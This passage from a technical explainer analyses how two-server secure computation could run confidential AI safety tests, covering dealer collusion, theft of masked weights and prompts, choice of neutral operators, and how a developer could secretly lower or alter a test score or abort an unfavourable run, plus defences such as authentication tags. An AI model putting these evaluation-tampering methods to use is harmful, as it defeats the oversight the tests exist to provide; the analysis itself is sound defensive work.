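If the dealer colludes with either server, the two can recover every weight, prompt and intermediate value by subtracting the dealer's masks from the masked values, which both servers hold. In the ReLU example, the servers saw 6 and the dealer had picked 9 as the mask, so the secret input was $6 - 9 = -3$, or 13 modulo 16. The masked output was 4 and its mask was also 4, so the output was 0.

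Beaver triples have the same weakness. In the earlier multiplication, adding the dealer's 11 to the opened 60 gives 71, which reduces modulo 64 to the secret weight, 7.

Even part of a mask can reveal information about the value it hides, so Ma and colleagues pad their keys to a standard length. Suppose the dealer reveals only that the mask in the ReLU example was 8 or more. The masked value 6 then stands for either 7 or a number from −8 to −2. Seven of these eight possibilities are negative, so knowing one bit of the mask nearly reveals the sign.

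The security proofs do not rule out any of this, because they cover only one dishonest party at a time. Boyle and colleagues describe using an outside dealer as "settling for security against a single corrupted party". Researchers still accept that limit to save time, for example in *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction*. Some three-server systems that use no dealer have the same limit. They give the servers overlapping shares, and any two servers together can break the secrecy, according to the survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025).

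### The evaluator's encrypted copy of the model

In the direct arrangement, the institute's server receives every weight in masked form. Sigma uses 48-bit numbers for Llama2-7B, so the 7 billion masked weights take up about 42 GB. This file is an encrypted copy of the whole model, and the dealer has the masks needed to decrypt it. If the masks are truly random, no amount of computing power can recover the weights without them. An ordinary computer could subtract the masks in minutes if the dealer shared them with the institute.

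Collusion would expose the weights as Sigma rounds them, to multiples of 1/4,096. This copy should work almost as well as the original, since Sigma uses the same rounded weights and is nearly as accurate as PyTorch.

Gupta and colleagues do not say whether the model's owner sends the masked weights once or again for every prompt. The 12 GB of traffic they measured for one pass is too small to include the masked weights. Sending them once is possible in principle, since Otak, a two-server system described in *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (2020), loads each model once for many requests. However, about 48 GB of Sigma's keys for each pass do not depend on the prompt's length, which suggests that the dealer may make new weight masks every time. The owner would then have to send a new masked copy of the weights for each prompt.

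Using new masks on the weights for each question would not limit the damage from collusion. After 1,000 questions, the institute would have 1,000 encrypted copies of the same weights, and it could recover them with the masks for any one copy. The prompts are less exposed because each has its own masks, so if the company obtained the masks for ten questions, it could read only those ten.

### Which coalitions learn what

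| Arrangement | Who pools what they hold | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Dealer and evaluator | The weights |
| Direct | Dealer and developer | The questions, the correct answers and the result for each question |
| Direct | Developer and evaluator | Only what they choose to show each other |
| Outsourced | Both operators | The weights and the whole test |
| Outsourced | Dealer and either operator | The weights and the whole test |
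| Outsourced | Developer or evaluator, with only the dealer or only one operator | Nothing new about the other side's secret |

If the dealer and the company collude in the direct arrangement, they can subtract the masks from the masked prompts to get the list of numbers that represents each token. The company can then match each list with a row in its own table of weights to read the text. They can recover the correct answers by the same subtraction. In the grading example, the servers saw 1 for the correct answer and its mask was 14. Since $1 - 14 = -13$, which is 3 modulo 16, the answer was option 3. The company could then train its next model on the whole test.

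If the company and the institute collude, neither steals the other's secret, because each can choose to hand over its own. But together they can deceive everyone else. They could publish a score without running the test, and the commitments would not reveal this. Or the institute could show the company the questions months before the test, which would then run correctly but produce a worthless score.

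In the outsourced arrangement, two colluding operators can recover every weight and prompt by adding their shares, without the dealer's help. They could also recover the masks from the FSS keys. The two servers' labels differ only on the path to the hidden number, so anyone with both keys can follow the differences to the correct leaf. Xue and colleagues warn that a server that obtained both parties' key material could find a mask this way.

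A company that colludes with only one server operator learns nothing new about the test if everyone follows the protocol. The operator has the masked prompts and one share of each mask, and the company can't derive the other share from its own weights. The protection is less clear if the operator also breaks the protocol. Xue and colleagues designed their system to withstand a cheating server, but their main guarantee does not cover a client that colludes with one.

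Outsourcing therefore makes collusion more damaging. Any two of the three parties that run the computation can collude to learn both secrets. In the direct arrangement, collusion between two parties does harm only if one of them is the dealer, and it exposes only one secret. How likely each pair is to collude depends on the organisations and their interests.

Eavesdropping can expose the same secrets as collusion. The messages between the servers add up to masked values, so a dealer that could read them could remove the masks without help from either server. An institute that intercepted the weight masks on their way to the company could decrypt its copy of the weights. Each of the three links therefore needs encryption, with keys that the remaining party does not have. In TRUCE, Rajore and colleagues encrypt the link between the two servers with TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects ordinary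 websites, and issue new certificates for each evaluation.

### Why nobody would notice

A colluding dealer can still send correct keys, and its partner can still follow the protocol exactly, because they do the subtraction afterwards on another computer. The honest party receives the same messages as it would without collusion, so it cannot detect the collusion by testing them.

Protocols that protect against cheating do not prevent this either. They attach a check to each value so that a server that changes a number gets caught, but colluding parties don't need to change any numbers to expose the data. Xue and colleagues' system has such checks, and their proof still assumes that an attacker controls at most one of the two servers.

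The colluders may need to exchange very little. If the dealer generated all its masks from one 128-bit seed, it could pass on just those 16 bytes, which are short enough to read out over the telephone. The program that turns the seed into masks may be public. A transfer of tens of gigabytes out of the company's network would normally raise an alarm, but here the company makes that transfer itself as part of the test.

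The first sign of collusion might be a copy of the model on the internet. If every weight in the copy were a multiple of 1/4,096, the company would have reason to suspect that it leaked through the evaluation. But a thief could remove this evidence by adding a little noise to the weights or training the model slightly further. Theft of the institute's test prompts could be harder to detect. The company's next model might refuse those prompts unusually often, but the company could attribute this to improved safety training.

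### Collusion years later

The institute can keep its encrypted copy indefinitely, since 42 GB fits on a memory stick and the 5.4 terabytes estimated earlier for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would fit on one large hard disk. Years later, someone might buy the dealer, or a former employee might sell its old records. Anyone who then combined the masks with the encrypted copy would have the model. The non-collusion assumption therefore has to hold for as long as both files exist and the model still needs to be secret.

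That period differs between the two secrets. A commercial model may lose much of its value within a few years as better ones appear, but a version without safety training could stay dangerous for longer. Expert questions and answers about biological weapons could remain dangerous for decades, and a company's server may still hold them in masked form.

Deletion can shorten the period of exposure. The company is safe if, before the two collude, either the institute properly destroys the masked weights or the dealer properly destroys the masks. The dealer must also delete its seeds and any backups, because it could use a surviving seed to recreate every mask.

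The dealer can delete its records before the test begins because, as Boyle and colleagues point out, it can stay offline during the computation. It could deliver all the keys and erase its own copies before the company sends its masked weights. An honest dealer would then have no keys left to reveal by the time there were weights to unmask.

This order requires each server to store all its keys at once, about 255 terabytes for the 1,000 multiple-choice questions. If the dealer instead makes keys during the test and the weight masks stay the same throughout, it has to keep those masks until the last batch, because it needs them to compute the products that go with each new prompt.

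The company must also protect its own records. The dealer sent it all the weight masks, and a poorly protected backup of them would be as useful to the institute as the weights themselves. In the outsourced arrangement, the two operators could still pool their shares after the dealer deletes its records, so at least one operator must also delete its shares and keys.

Deletion cannot undo a leak that has already happened. An outsider also cannot confirm that a dealer kept no copy, since the dealer could write down a seed before erasing its disks in front of witnesses. Deletion protects against later theft and against a dealer whose intentions change, but not against one that was dishonest from the start.

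### Theft from an honest dealer

Non-collusion can fail even if the dealer is honest. If the institute, or one of its employees, hacked into the dealer and copied the masks, it could recover the model as easily as if the dealer had handed them over. The dealer therefore has to be secure as well as honest, because a contract may discourage it from selling its records but will not prevent their theft.

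An outside thief would have to break into both the dealer and the institute's server, because the dealer's records alone are random numbers and the server alone holds only encrypted weights. With a neutral intermediary, one break-in would be enough. Under either method, a thief could still steal the weights by breaking into only the company's own computers, which hold them in readable form. Separating the dealer from the institute protects the weights less if both use the same cloud provider or administrators, because one weakness could then expose both.

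This is a reason to be cautious about a proposal in *LLAMA* (Gupta, Kumaraswamy and colleagues, 2022), which describes a secure-computation library unrelated to Meta's models. *LLAMA* suggests that the software's vendor could act as the dealer, since both sides already trust it to supply correct code. Although the two sides can inspect the code, or pay someone to do so, they cannot inspect what a dealer has kept. A vendor that also has remote access to the servers for updates could collect both the masks and the masked values, and a thief who broke into the vendor's systems might be able to do the same.

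## Can competing organisations be trusted not to collude?

Papers on two-server systems usually assume that suitable operators exist and say little about who they would be. In *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) list seven that do so. They argue that the assumption hides a hard problem, because these systems depend on separate organisations for their security and a single organisation can't provide that separation alone. It can rent servers from two cloud companies, but it would hold the passwords to both, so a thief who stole those passwords could combine the shares. To get real separation, it has to persuade another organisation to run one of the servers and give up its own control over that server.

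An AI safety test in the direct arrangement starts from a better position, because the company and the institute are already separate organisations. But they still lack a neutral dealer. Being neutral between two parties with opposed interests is harder than being independent of one of them.

Dauterman and colleagues propose that users check the separation between servers instead of taking it on trust. Each server would run in a secure enclave and keep a permanent log of the code it has run. The servers would use different makes of hardware, so that a flaw in one make would not expose everything. In a prototype, the time to produce one server's part of a digital signature rose from 10.2 to 15.8 milliseconds. These checks can reveal that a server ran altered code, but if an operator can read the masks or shares, they cannot reveal that the operator copied them to another computer.

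*Flock* (Kaviani, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes a different approach, in which the user's own software opens accounts with several cloud companies and starts a server on each, so the organisation that provides the service never controls those servers. This made five cryptographic tasks 5% slower on average. The cloud bill was between 0.68 and 2.27 times that of a conventional set-up, depending on how busy the servers were.

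Flock works because the user who controls the servers also owns the secret. Kaviani and colleagues limit it to computations in which all private inputs belong to one user. This rules out a safety test, because the company owns the weights and the institute owns the prompts. If the institute opened the accounts for both servers, it could read the weights, and if the company opened them, it could read the prompts. Each could open an account for its own server, but that is the same as the direct arrangement, and neither could safely open an account for the dealer.

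### How working systems chose their operators

Danish sugar beet farmers faced a similar problem in 2008, when they wanted to trade production contracts by auction. Danisco, which bought their beets, could have run the auction, but according to ERCIM News, farmers were reluctant to show it their bids, which reveal a farmer's finances and productivity. The farmers' association could not run it alone either, because the contracts could also serve as security for debts to Danisco. An outside consultancy would have been very expensive. Instead, three servers computed the price from hidden bids. Danisco ran one, the association another, and a research project the third.

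The direct arrangement relies on the same kind of opposing interests. Danisco and the farmers had little reason to pool their data, and the researchers had no stake in the price.

In 2020, Apple and Google wanted statistics from their phone software that warned people of exposure to Covid-19. They used Prio, which splits each phone's data between two servers that can compute only totals. The US National Institutes of Health ran one server, and the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates for websites, ran the other.

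*Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan, 2022) explains that the project team put one server on Amazon's cloud and the other on Google's so that nobody could reassemble the data. A program on Amazon's cloud then had to exchange credentials four times to read a file on Google's, and the team could have left a security hole in any of the components involved. Testing was difficult because the organisations did not share a release process or "even calendar server". Google, which hosted one of the servers, was also a partner in the project.

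Mozilla uses a successor to this system to collect statistics from its Firefox browser. Mozilla runs one server, and ISRG runs the other through a service called Divvi Up. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) argues that ISRG would have a strong incentive to refuse if Mozilla tried to persuade it to cheat, because ISRG has staked its reputation on running the service faithfully. According to *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026), the service has processed more than 4.5 billion reports, and the hardest barrier was finding an independent party willing to run the second server.

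The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft standard behind Divvi Up divides the work among servers so that none of them sees a user's data if at least one follows the protocol honestly (IETF, 2023). With a dealer, one honest server is not enough, because the dealer could collude with the other server.

Meta and Mozilla have also proposed a three-server system for measuring whether advertisements lead to purchases. When a participant in the standards group asked who would run the servers, Taubeneck (2022) replied in *What parties will participate in helper party networks?* that the proposal was intentionally abstract about this because it was a policy question. Taubeneck wrote that, for the protocol, "we have to assume" that a group of operators trusted not to collude will exist.

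In a Singapore trial, a university, the cloud company Akamai and the Estonian firm Cybernetica ran the servers. According to *Digital Advertising in a Paradigm Without 3rd Party Cookies*, a report from Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, the partners chose different clouds and countries so that a breach of one cloud, or a police raid in one country, would not expose anyone's data. The servers were in Denmark, Germany and Sweden, but they ran on the clouds of three American companies, Amazon, Akamai and Microsoft. The trial tested speed and organisation, but it used synthetic data, so nobody had a reason to collude.

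None of these systems protects anything as valuable as a leading model's weights. A single Firefox report is worth almost nothing to a thief, and ISRG would risk its whole reputation, and that of Let's Encrypt, by helping to read it. A model's weights are one file that may have cost tens of millions of dollars or more to produce, and a thief needs to succeed only once to take it. Reputation is a weaker deterrent when the dealer could gain more from a single theft than from years of honest business.

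The closest match to model weights in the value at stake is cryptocurrency, where whoever holds a customer's signing key can take the customer's money. Custody companies split these keys among several devices, and Kaviani and colleagues say that such systems protect billions of dollars. But in the companies that Dauterman and colleagues surveyed, one firm installs and maintains all the devices, and customers cannot check that the firm has separated them. Many other wallets split the key only between the company and the customer because further operators are hard to find. The separation between operators is therefore often weaker in cryptocurrency than in Firefox.

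### Who could be the dealer?

The company and the institute would probably choose among five kinds of organisation. An outsourced test would also need two server operators, and the same ties would matter for them.

| Candidate | Investment ties | Money from the developer | Hosting | Staff | Legal orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | May own part of the developer | Large customer | May already host both servers | May have its own AI researchers | Can reach data in many countries |
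| Rival developer | May have the same investors | Usually none | May rent from the same cloud | Researchers move between rivals | Often from the same government |
| Government institute | None | None | May rent a commercial cloud | May recruit from developers | Cannot easily refuse its own government |
| Nonprofit auditor | None | Grants or free model access | Usually rents a commercial cloud | May recruit from developers | From its home country |
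| Specialist firm | Depends on its owners | Fees | Can own its machines | Fewer links with developers | Can be outside both sides' countries |

**Cloud companies** could easily make and deliver hundreds of terabytes of keys, but some have a financial interest in the evaluation's result. Anthropic's preliminary filing for its stock market listing projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic has also committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over a decade, and Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic stake in one quarter (Fortune, 2026).

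Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners", and EconoTimes reports that Amazon and Google hold shares of this kind. Non-voting shares limit the two companies' control over Anthropic, but a dealer's neutrality depends on whether it profits when the developer does well. If Anthropic were the company in the example, Amazon would have little reason to help the institute take the weights, since a leak would reduce the value of its shares. It would have more reason to help Anthropic see the questions. Google's interests are more mixed because it also sells a competing model. The filing describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as being at once Anthropic's "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

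A cloud company can also undermine the separation without being the dealer. In the TRUCE experiments, Rajore and colleagues ran both servers as virtual machines on Azure, their employer Microsoft's cloud. This was safe because the models and datasets were public, and the results are still good evidence about speed, but they don't show that two organisations can keep their servers apart. In a confidential test on one cloud, an administrator with access to both machines could combine their contents, even if different organisations had rented them. Using two clouds would prevent this but could slow the test considerably, since Sigma depends on a fast link between the servers.

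**A government institute** has no shares in the developer and does not need its fees. The National Institutes of Health's role in the Covid system is a precedent. But the evaluator in the example is also a public institute. If the dealer belonged to the same government, that government would control both the masks and the masked weights, and could order the two agencies to combine them. A company should therefore insist on a dealer outside the evaluator's government, especially if that government is foreign. A government dealer would suit a private evaluator better.

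Staff move between these organisations too. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the research centre from which METR grew, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Such moves are not evidence of misconduct, and they are useful because few people understand these models well enough to test them. But a dealer does not need that expertise, because it only has to generate random numbers, deliver them and delete its copies. It can therefore hire people with no links to either side and bar them from working for either for some years afterwards.

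**A nonprofit auditor** has no shareholders who would profit from a theft, but it may depend on developers for money or access. METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has used free access to their models. Its staff now also work inside Anthropic, so it would be an awkward choice of dealer for an Anthropic test even if everyone were honest.

ISRG has more relevant experience because it has already run one server for several organisations, but its supporters include AI developers. ISRG's *Divvi Up Receives Funding from Internet Society Foundation and Meta* announced a grant from Meta, and Divvi Up had earlier raised more than $1 million from four funders, including Google. The grants supported a service for private statistics, not tests of Meta's or Google's models. Before ISRG dealt keys for such a test, the evaluator would want to know how much of ISRG's budget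 those companies provide.

**A specialist firm** such as Cybernetica could sell the service to both sides. In *Trust issues*, an essay on companies that help protect internet users' privacy, shivankaul calls this business "trust-as-a-service" and notes that the money comes from the companies whose conduct the third party is supposed to limit. Shivankaul also worries that very few firms can afford the infrastructure. That is less of a problem here, because a dealer serves two customers, whereas the firms in the essay must handle traffic from very large numbers of users. The company and the institute could each pay half of the fee in advance, so that neither could withhold payment.

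A small firm has less to lose, though. Suppose a dealer could sell the masks for an amount $G$, would be caught with probability $p$, and would lose $L$ if caught. Leaving conscience aside, selling them pays if

$$G > pL.$$

If the dealer could sell the masks for $50 million and had a 5% chance of being caught, deterring it would require a potential loss of at least $1 billion. Amazon could lose that much, but a specialist firm with a few hundred employees could not, because its whole business is worth less. Penalties are often the weakest deterrent for the candidates with the fewest ties to AI developers. The chance of detection is also likely to be low, because collusion doesn't change either side's protocol messages.

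### Does rivalry help?

At first sight, a rival developer looks like a good dealer for the institute. It does not want to help the company pass a safety test, so it should not reveal the questions. It also has to protect its reputation and perhaps its own models in later tests.

A rival would gain more from the weights than any other candidate for dealer. To recover them, it would need only the masked copy on the institute's server, which it could try to obtain by bribing one employee or breaking into one machine. The company that owns the weights would almost certainly refuse to take that risk with a competitor.

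Rivals can also share interests. If the institute plans to use the same test on both developers, both would benefit from seeing it. The rival could give the company the masks in return for a copy of the unmasked questions, and each could then prepare its next model. European carmakers made a comparable bargain. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The three companies competed for customers, but the agreement saved each of them effort.

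AI developers have cooperated openly on safety tests. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other, and each reported faults in the other's models. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of use. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for safety tests.

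The exercise is evidence that competitors will help test each other's models when both can gain and neither risks much. The models were already on sale, and neither company gave the other its weights. Each sent its test prompts to the other's servers unencrypted, so the developer could read them. Acting as dealer for a confidential test of an unreleased model would require much more trust.

The direct arrangement also relies on rivalry, in this case between the company and the institute. But a paid evaluator may want the same score as its customer. It may hope that a reassuring result on a weapons test will please the developer and lead to more work or early access to the next model.

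FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, shows how money can make it unclear whether two organisations are independent. The research group Epoch AI published it in November 2024. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but its contract with Epoch kept the partnership confidential until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model in December. OpenAI announced then that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, far more than any earlier model. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems learned of OpenAI's role only afterwards.

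Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and acknowledged it should have been more open with contributors. It also arranged for OpenAI not to receive the solutions to 50 problems. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But outsiders could not verify the verbal agreement, and for several weeks they did not know it existed.

Two-server computation would not have prevented any of this, because Epoch deliberately gave OpenAI access. A cryptographic protocol can keep the evaluator's questions secret only while the evaluator wants them secret. Anyone relying on a private score therefore needs to know who paid for the test, who owns the questions and who has seen them, all of which can be published without revealing the questions.

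### What could deter collusion?

After the Singapore trial, the country's data protection commission recommended contracts and audits to stop server operators from colluding, and suggested exploring technical safeguards that could prevent or flag collusion (IMDA report). Contracts are the easiest of these measures to apply to a dealer. A contract could forbid the dealer to keep or share masks, require it to report any change of ownership, and bar it from other work for either side for a fixed period. It could also let the company and the institute veto the dealer's suppliers, so that all three don't use the same cloud provider.

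The inequality above shows that contracts have a limited ability to deter collusion. A penalty deters only in proportion to the chance of detection, and a small firm cannot pay a very large penalty. Insurance could cover some of the company's loss, but it would not recover the weights, and insuring the dealer might weaken the dealer's incentive to be careful.

Audits can raise the chance of detection somewhat. An auditor can inspect the dealer's code before the test, watch how the dealer generates and deletes the masks, and review records of what left its network. These checks work well against carelessness or an employee acting alone, but badly against a dealer whose management intends to cheat, because a seed is easy to copy unseen.

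**Separate jurisdictions** help protect against legal orders, which can force honest organisations to collude. Jain and Savage, who work at Meta, describe the servers in the advertising system as "trusted not to collude or be collectively coerced". An order to the dealer alone would produce only random numbers, so the risk comes from a government that can give orders to both the dealer and the institute, or to the companies that host their machines. The US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, lets American authorities demand data that American providers control, even when it is stored abroad. Using three European countries, as the Singapore trial did, therefore gives less protection if all the hosts are American.

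With function secret sharing, a distant dealer slows the test only slightly, because it can finish its work beforehand. It could send the keys by courier. Each server's keys for the multiple-choice test take up 255 terabytes, which would fit on about a dozen large hard disks, and the dealer should encrypt these for the journey. If the dealer was in a third country, used its own machines and had already deleted its records, it would have nothing to hand over when an order arrived. An order that arrived before the deletion could still compel it to keep a copy, and might forbid it to warn anyone.

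Cryptographers have also tried to make collusion leave evidence. In traceable secret sharing, which Vipul Goyal, Yifan Song and Akshayaram Srinivasan introduced in 2021, several servers hold shares of a secret. If some servers sell their shares, or a program with the shares hidden inside, an investigator who obtains what they sold can identify those servers and prove their involvement to a judge. The scheme also protects honest servers from false accusations.

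Tracing is hard to apply to a system with a dealer. It works on material that comes to light, but a dealer that colludes with the institute doesn't need to offer anything for sale. If the weight masks appeared on the internet, either the dealer or the company could have leaked them, because the dealer gives the company the same masks. An FSS system would need a new design in which the two copies differed detectably but still worked, and no published system has one.

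A simpler method would be for the company to mark the weights themselves, by making tiny random changes to some of them before each evaluation and recording the changes. If a stolen model later appeared with those changes, the company would know which evaluation it came from. In the direct arrangement, that would implicate both the dealer and the institute, since neither could have recovered the weights alone. But further training could blur these marks too, and the company could not tell from them whether the two had colluded or one of them had suffered a break-in. The marks also would not convince an outsider who suspected the company of leaking its own marked copy.

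Another approach is to reward colluders for reporting each other. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million in the emissions case because it had reported the cartel. *Secret sharing with snitching*, a 2024 proposal by Stefan Dziembowski and colleagues, builds a similar incentive into the cryptography. Reconstructing the secret takes a very large number of calculations, which can be done in reasonable time only on a single machine. The colluders therefore have to combine their shares on one machine, and its owner gets proof of the others' collusion, which it can use to claim a deposit from them.

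That protection depends on making reconstruction difficult. With FSS and a dealer, reconstruction is just subtraction, which creates no proof. The protocol works only if the masks are easy to add and remove, so it has no obvious place for the heavy calculation.

A cruder version would work with existing FSS systems. The dealer could generate all its masks from one seed, publish a commitment to the seed and pay a large deposit into a neutral account. Anyone else who presented the seed would receive the deposit, which would give the institute, or one of the dealer's own employees, a reason to expose a leak. The reward would also encourage people to steal the seed. And a dealer could collude without risking its deposit by passing on the weight masks instead of the seed.

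## What if a party cheats without colluding?

The security proofs for Sigma and FuseFSS assume that both servers follow the protocol. This is a strong assumption in a safety test, because the company gains from a reassuring score and each organisation runs its own server with software that the other cannot inspect. If the institute fears that the company would train on leaked prompts, it should also fear that the company would change a few numbers during the run.

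### Changing the score

At the end of the multiple-choice test, the two servers exchange numbers that add up to the masked total. Suppose the model answered 620 of the 1,000 questions correctly. If the company's server subtracts 200 from its number before sending it, the published score is 420. The institute cannot detect the change, because the correct number would have looked just as random. The company doesn't need to know the true score or any of the questions to do this. Its main risk is subtracting too much. If the model had answered only 150 questions correctly, the score would be −50, which would expose the cheating.

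The company could also add errors to its shares inside the model, which would make the model answer like a weaker one. Errors can leak secrets too. As Xue and colleagues explain, an error changes the result of a comparison only if the secret is close to the threshold. For example, adding 5 to a number changes its sign only if the number is between −5 and −1. So if the company sees that the score has changed, it learns something about a number that depends on the institute's prompt.

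A correct answer does not prove honesty either. *Conan* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on older protocols that use garbled circuits. The model's owner builds a circuit that leaves out the customer's mask, reads the values inside the model, and still returns the right answer.

### Learning the weights from altered shares

The institute could cheat to learn the weights. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed that a dishonest customer could extract a model from many of the semi-honest protocols of the time. The attack needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack using only a model's ordinary answers.

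The attack works by disabling the ReLUs. The customer adds a large number to its share before each ReLU and subtracts it afterwards. If the secret is −3 and the customer adds 1,000, the ReLU receives 997 and leaves it unchanged, and subtracting 1,000 gives −3 again. Without working ReLUs, the network is a system of linear equations, which is much easier to solve for the weights. According to Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues' conference slides for *MUSE*, the attack recovers the weights exactly, and they ran it on networks with 60 times as many weights as the earlier attack could handle.

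GeLU would not stop this attack, because it also leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. But a language model also contains softmax and normalisation, which the same trick does not remove. The attacker also needs the model's detailed outputs, which is another reason for the company not to reveal logits.

An institute could also enter malformed prompts. For each token, it should enter a list with a single 1 and 0s everywhere else, but it could enter a list containing 1,000 or several nonzero entries, giving the model values that no real text produces. The servers can prevent this by checking that every entry equals its own square, which only 0 and 1 do, and that the entries add up to 1.

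### Stopping a run and sending false keys

Whoever holds the mask for the total learns the score as soon as the other side's number arrives. If the company holds the mask, it can read a bad score, refuse to send its own number, and blame a network fault. Xue and colleagues list this among the attacks their protocol does not prevent. Protocols designed to withstand malicious parties usually offer "security with abort", meaning an honest party receives either the correct result or none.

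The company and the institute need rules as well as cryptography. Only the institute should hold the mask, so the company must send its number before anyone knows the score. The two sides should also publish a record of every run that starts, and treat an unexplained stop by the company as a failed test. Outsiders may still not know which side stopped a run, and the institute could stop a run to suppress a score it dislikes.

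The dealer can corrupt a score without contacting either side. In the earlier multiplication, the dealer supplied shares of $11 \times 20$, which is 28 modulo 64. If it had supplied shares of 29, the servers would have computed 7 times 5 as 36. The dealer could more easily give the institute a mask for the final total that is 200 too large, which would lower the score by 200. A cloud company that owns part of the developer might want to lower the score if it were the dealer, while a rival of the developer might want to raise it.

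### How tags reveal a changed share

Protocols that protect against malicious servers attach an authentication tag to every secret. The dealer picks a random number $\Delta$, the tag key, and gives each server a share of it. For every secret $x$, the servers hold shares of both $x$ and its tag, $\Delta x$. *VerifyML* (2022), for example, uses these tagged values, which it calls "authenticated shares", when a possibly dishonest owner submits a model for a fairness check.

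Suppose a model answers 7 questions correctly, and the servers work modulo 101. After they open the total, each server multiplies it by its share of the tag key and subtracts the product from its share of the tag. If nobody cheats, the two differences add up to zero, because $\Delta x - \Delta x = 0$. In the last row of the table, the company sends 47 instead of 50 to lower the score to 4.

| | Company's server | Institute's server | Sum modulo 101 |
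|---|---|---|---|
| Tag key $\Delta$ | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Correct answers $x$ | 50 | 58 | 7 |
| Tag $\Delta x$ | 33 | 45 | 78 |
| Check if the servers open 7 | 29 | 72 | 0 |
| Check if the servers open 4 | 74 | 46 | 19 |

To pass the check, the company would have to change its result by exactly $3\Delta$. It does not know $\Delta$, so it has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing correctly. Xue and colleagues work modulo $2^{61} - 1$, which reduces the chance of a correct guess to less than one in two billion billion, and they use three independent tags for each value. Both servers must commit to their results before revealing them. Otherwise, the company could wait for the institute's 46 and answer with 55, which makes the sum zero.

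The same check defeats the attack in *Muse*, because an institute that adds 1,000 to its share cannot adjust the tag to match. The check also stops the company from learning about prompts by adding errors, because it fails whether or not the error would have changed a comparison.

Tags work best modulo a prime number. With 64-bit arithmetic modulo $2^{64}$, a server could change a value by $2^{63}$. The matching change to the tag is then either 0 or $2^{63}$, depending only on whether $\Delta$ is even or odd, so the server would guess it correctly half the time. *CompactTag* (2023) describes a system that still works modulo a power of two but adds extra bits to every number to fix this.

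Servers can carry tags through a whole model. They add two secrets' tags when they add the secrets, and they need tagged Beaver triples to multiply secrets. With FSS, the dealer makes keys that return shares of both the answer and $\Delta$ times the answer, so the keys are larger.

The servers can check many opened numbers at once by combining the checks with random multipliers, chosen after the numbers are fixed. A false number passes the combined check with a probability below $2/p$, where $p$ is the prime. The last check must come before anyone learns the score. Xue and colleagues also check each batch before the next step uses it, which nearly doubles the number of rounds. They modelled a run of BERT-Base, an older language model with about 110 million weights, over a connection with a 70-millisecond round trip. The run took 89.7 seconds with the checks and 50.5 seconds without them.

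### What protection costs

*SHARK* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to function secret sharing. Like Sigma, it uses two servers and a trusted dealer, but it also protects an honest server if the other one cheats. *LightShark*, a follow-up by Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2026), handles GPT, BERT and image models. It is 1.49 to 2.69 times faster than SHARK and reduces communication for BERT-Base by two thirds.

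Xue and colleagues estimate that a system of Shark's type needs 37.6 GB of keys and other material from the dealer for one BERT-Base query, compared with 17.1 GB for a semi-honest system. They estimate that the query takes the Shark-type system 43.9 seconds on a local network, including 37.6 seconds to send the dealer's material. These figures come from a performance model, not from measurements of Shark. The team built the model to compare such systems with its own design, which uses special chips as dealer and checker.

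If the same ratio held for Llama2-7B, each server would need about 560 GB of keys per question instead of 255 GB. At 9.4 gigabits per second, the dealer would take five and a half days instead of two and a half to send the keys for the institute's 1,000 questions. That is still feasible, so the extra data and time needed for protection are a weak reason to accept the semi-honest assumption.

Cheng, Xia and colleagues, in *Mosformer* (2025), use three servers and no outside dealer. Each server makes keys for the other two, and the system is secure if at most one of the three is dishonest. The team ran it on ordinary processors over a 1-gigabit network:

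| Model | Servers assumed to be | Online time | Preprocessing time | Total traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, 128 tokens | Semi-honest | 20 s | 323 s | 42 GB |
| BERT-Base, 128 tokens | Malicious | 59 s | 548 s | 72 GB |
| GPT-2, 64 tokens | Semi-honest | 10 s | 160 s | 21 GB |
| GPT-2, 64 tokens | Malicious | 39 s | 274 s | 37 GB |

Protection against cheating made the online phase three to four times slower and preprocessing 1.7 times slower. Both models are tiny by current standards, and Cheng and colleagues write that running modern large language models this way "remains impractical at present".

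### Checking the dealer's keys

Tags do not protect the servers from a dishonest dealer. A tag shows only that a number has not changed since the dealer issued it, so the dealer can put a valid tag on a false product such as the 29 above. Judging by their published descriptions, Shark and the systems modelled on it rely on the dealer to issue correct material.

Mosformer has to check its keys because any of the three servers might make false ones. A correct point-function key pair gives the two receiving servers shares of a list of zeros with a single 1 at a secret position. The servers add up the entries and reveal the sum, which should be 1. Then they multiply each entry by its position, add the results, and check that the total matches the position the key maker secret-shared with them. A list with a 2 and a −1 would also add up to 1, so Mosformer uses keys that come with a proof that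 at most one entry is nonzero.

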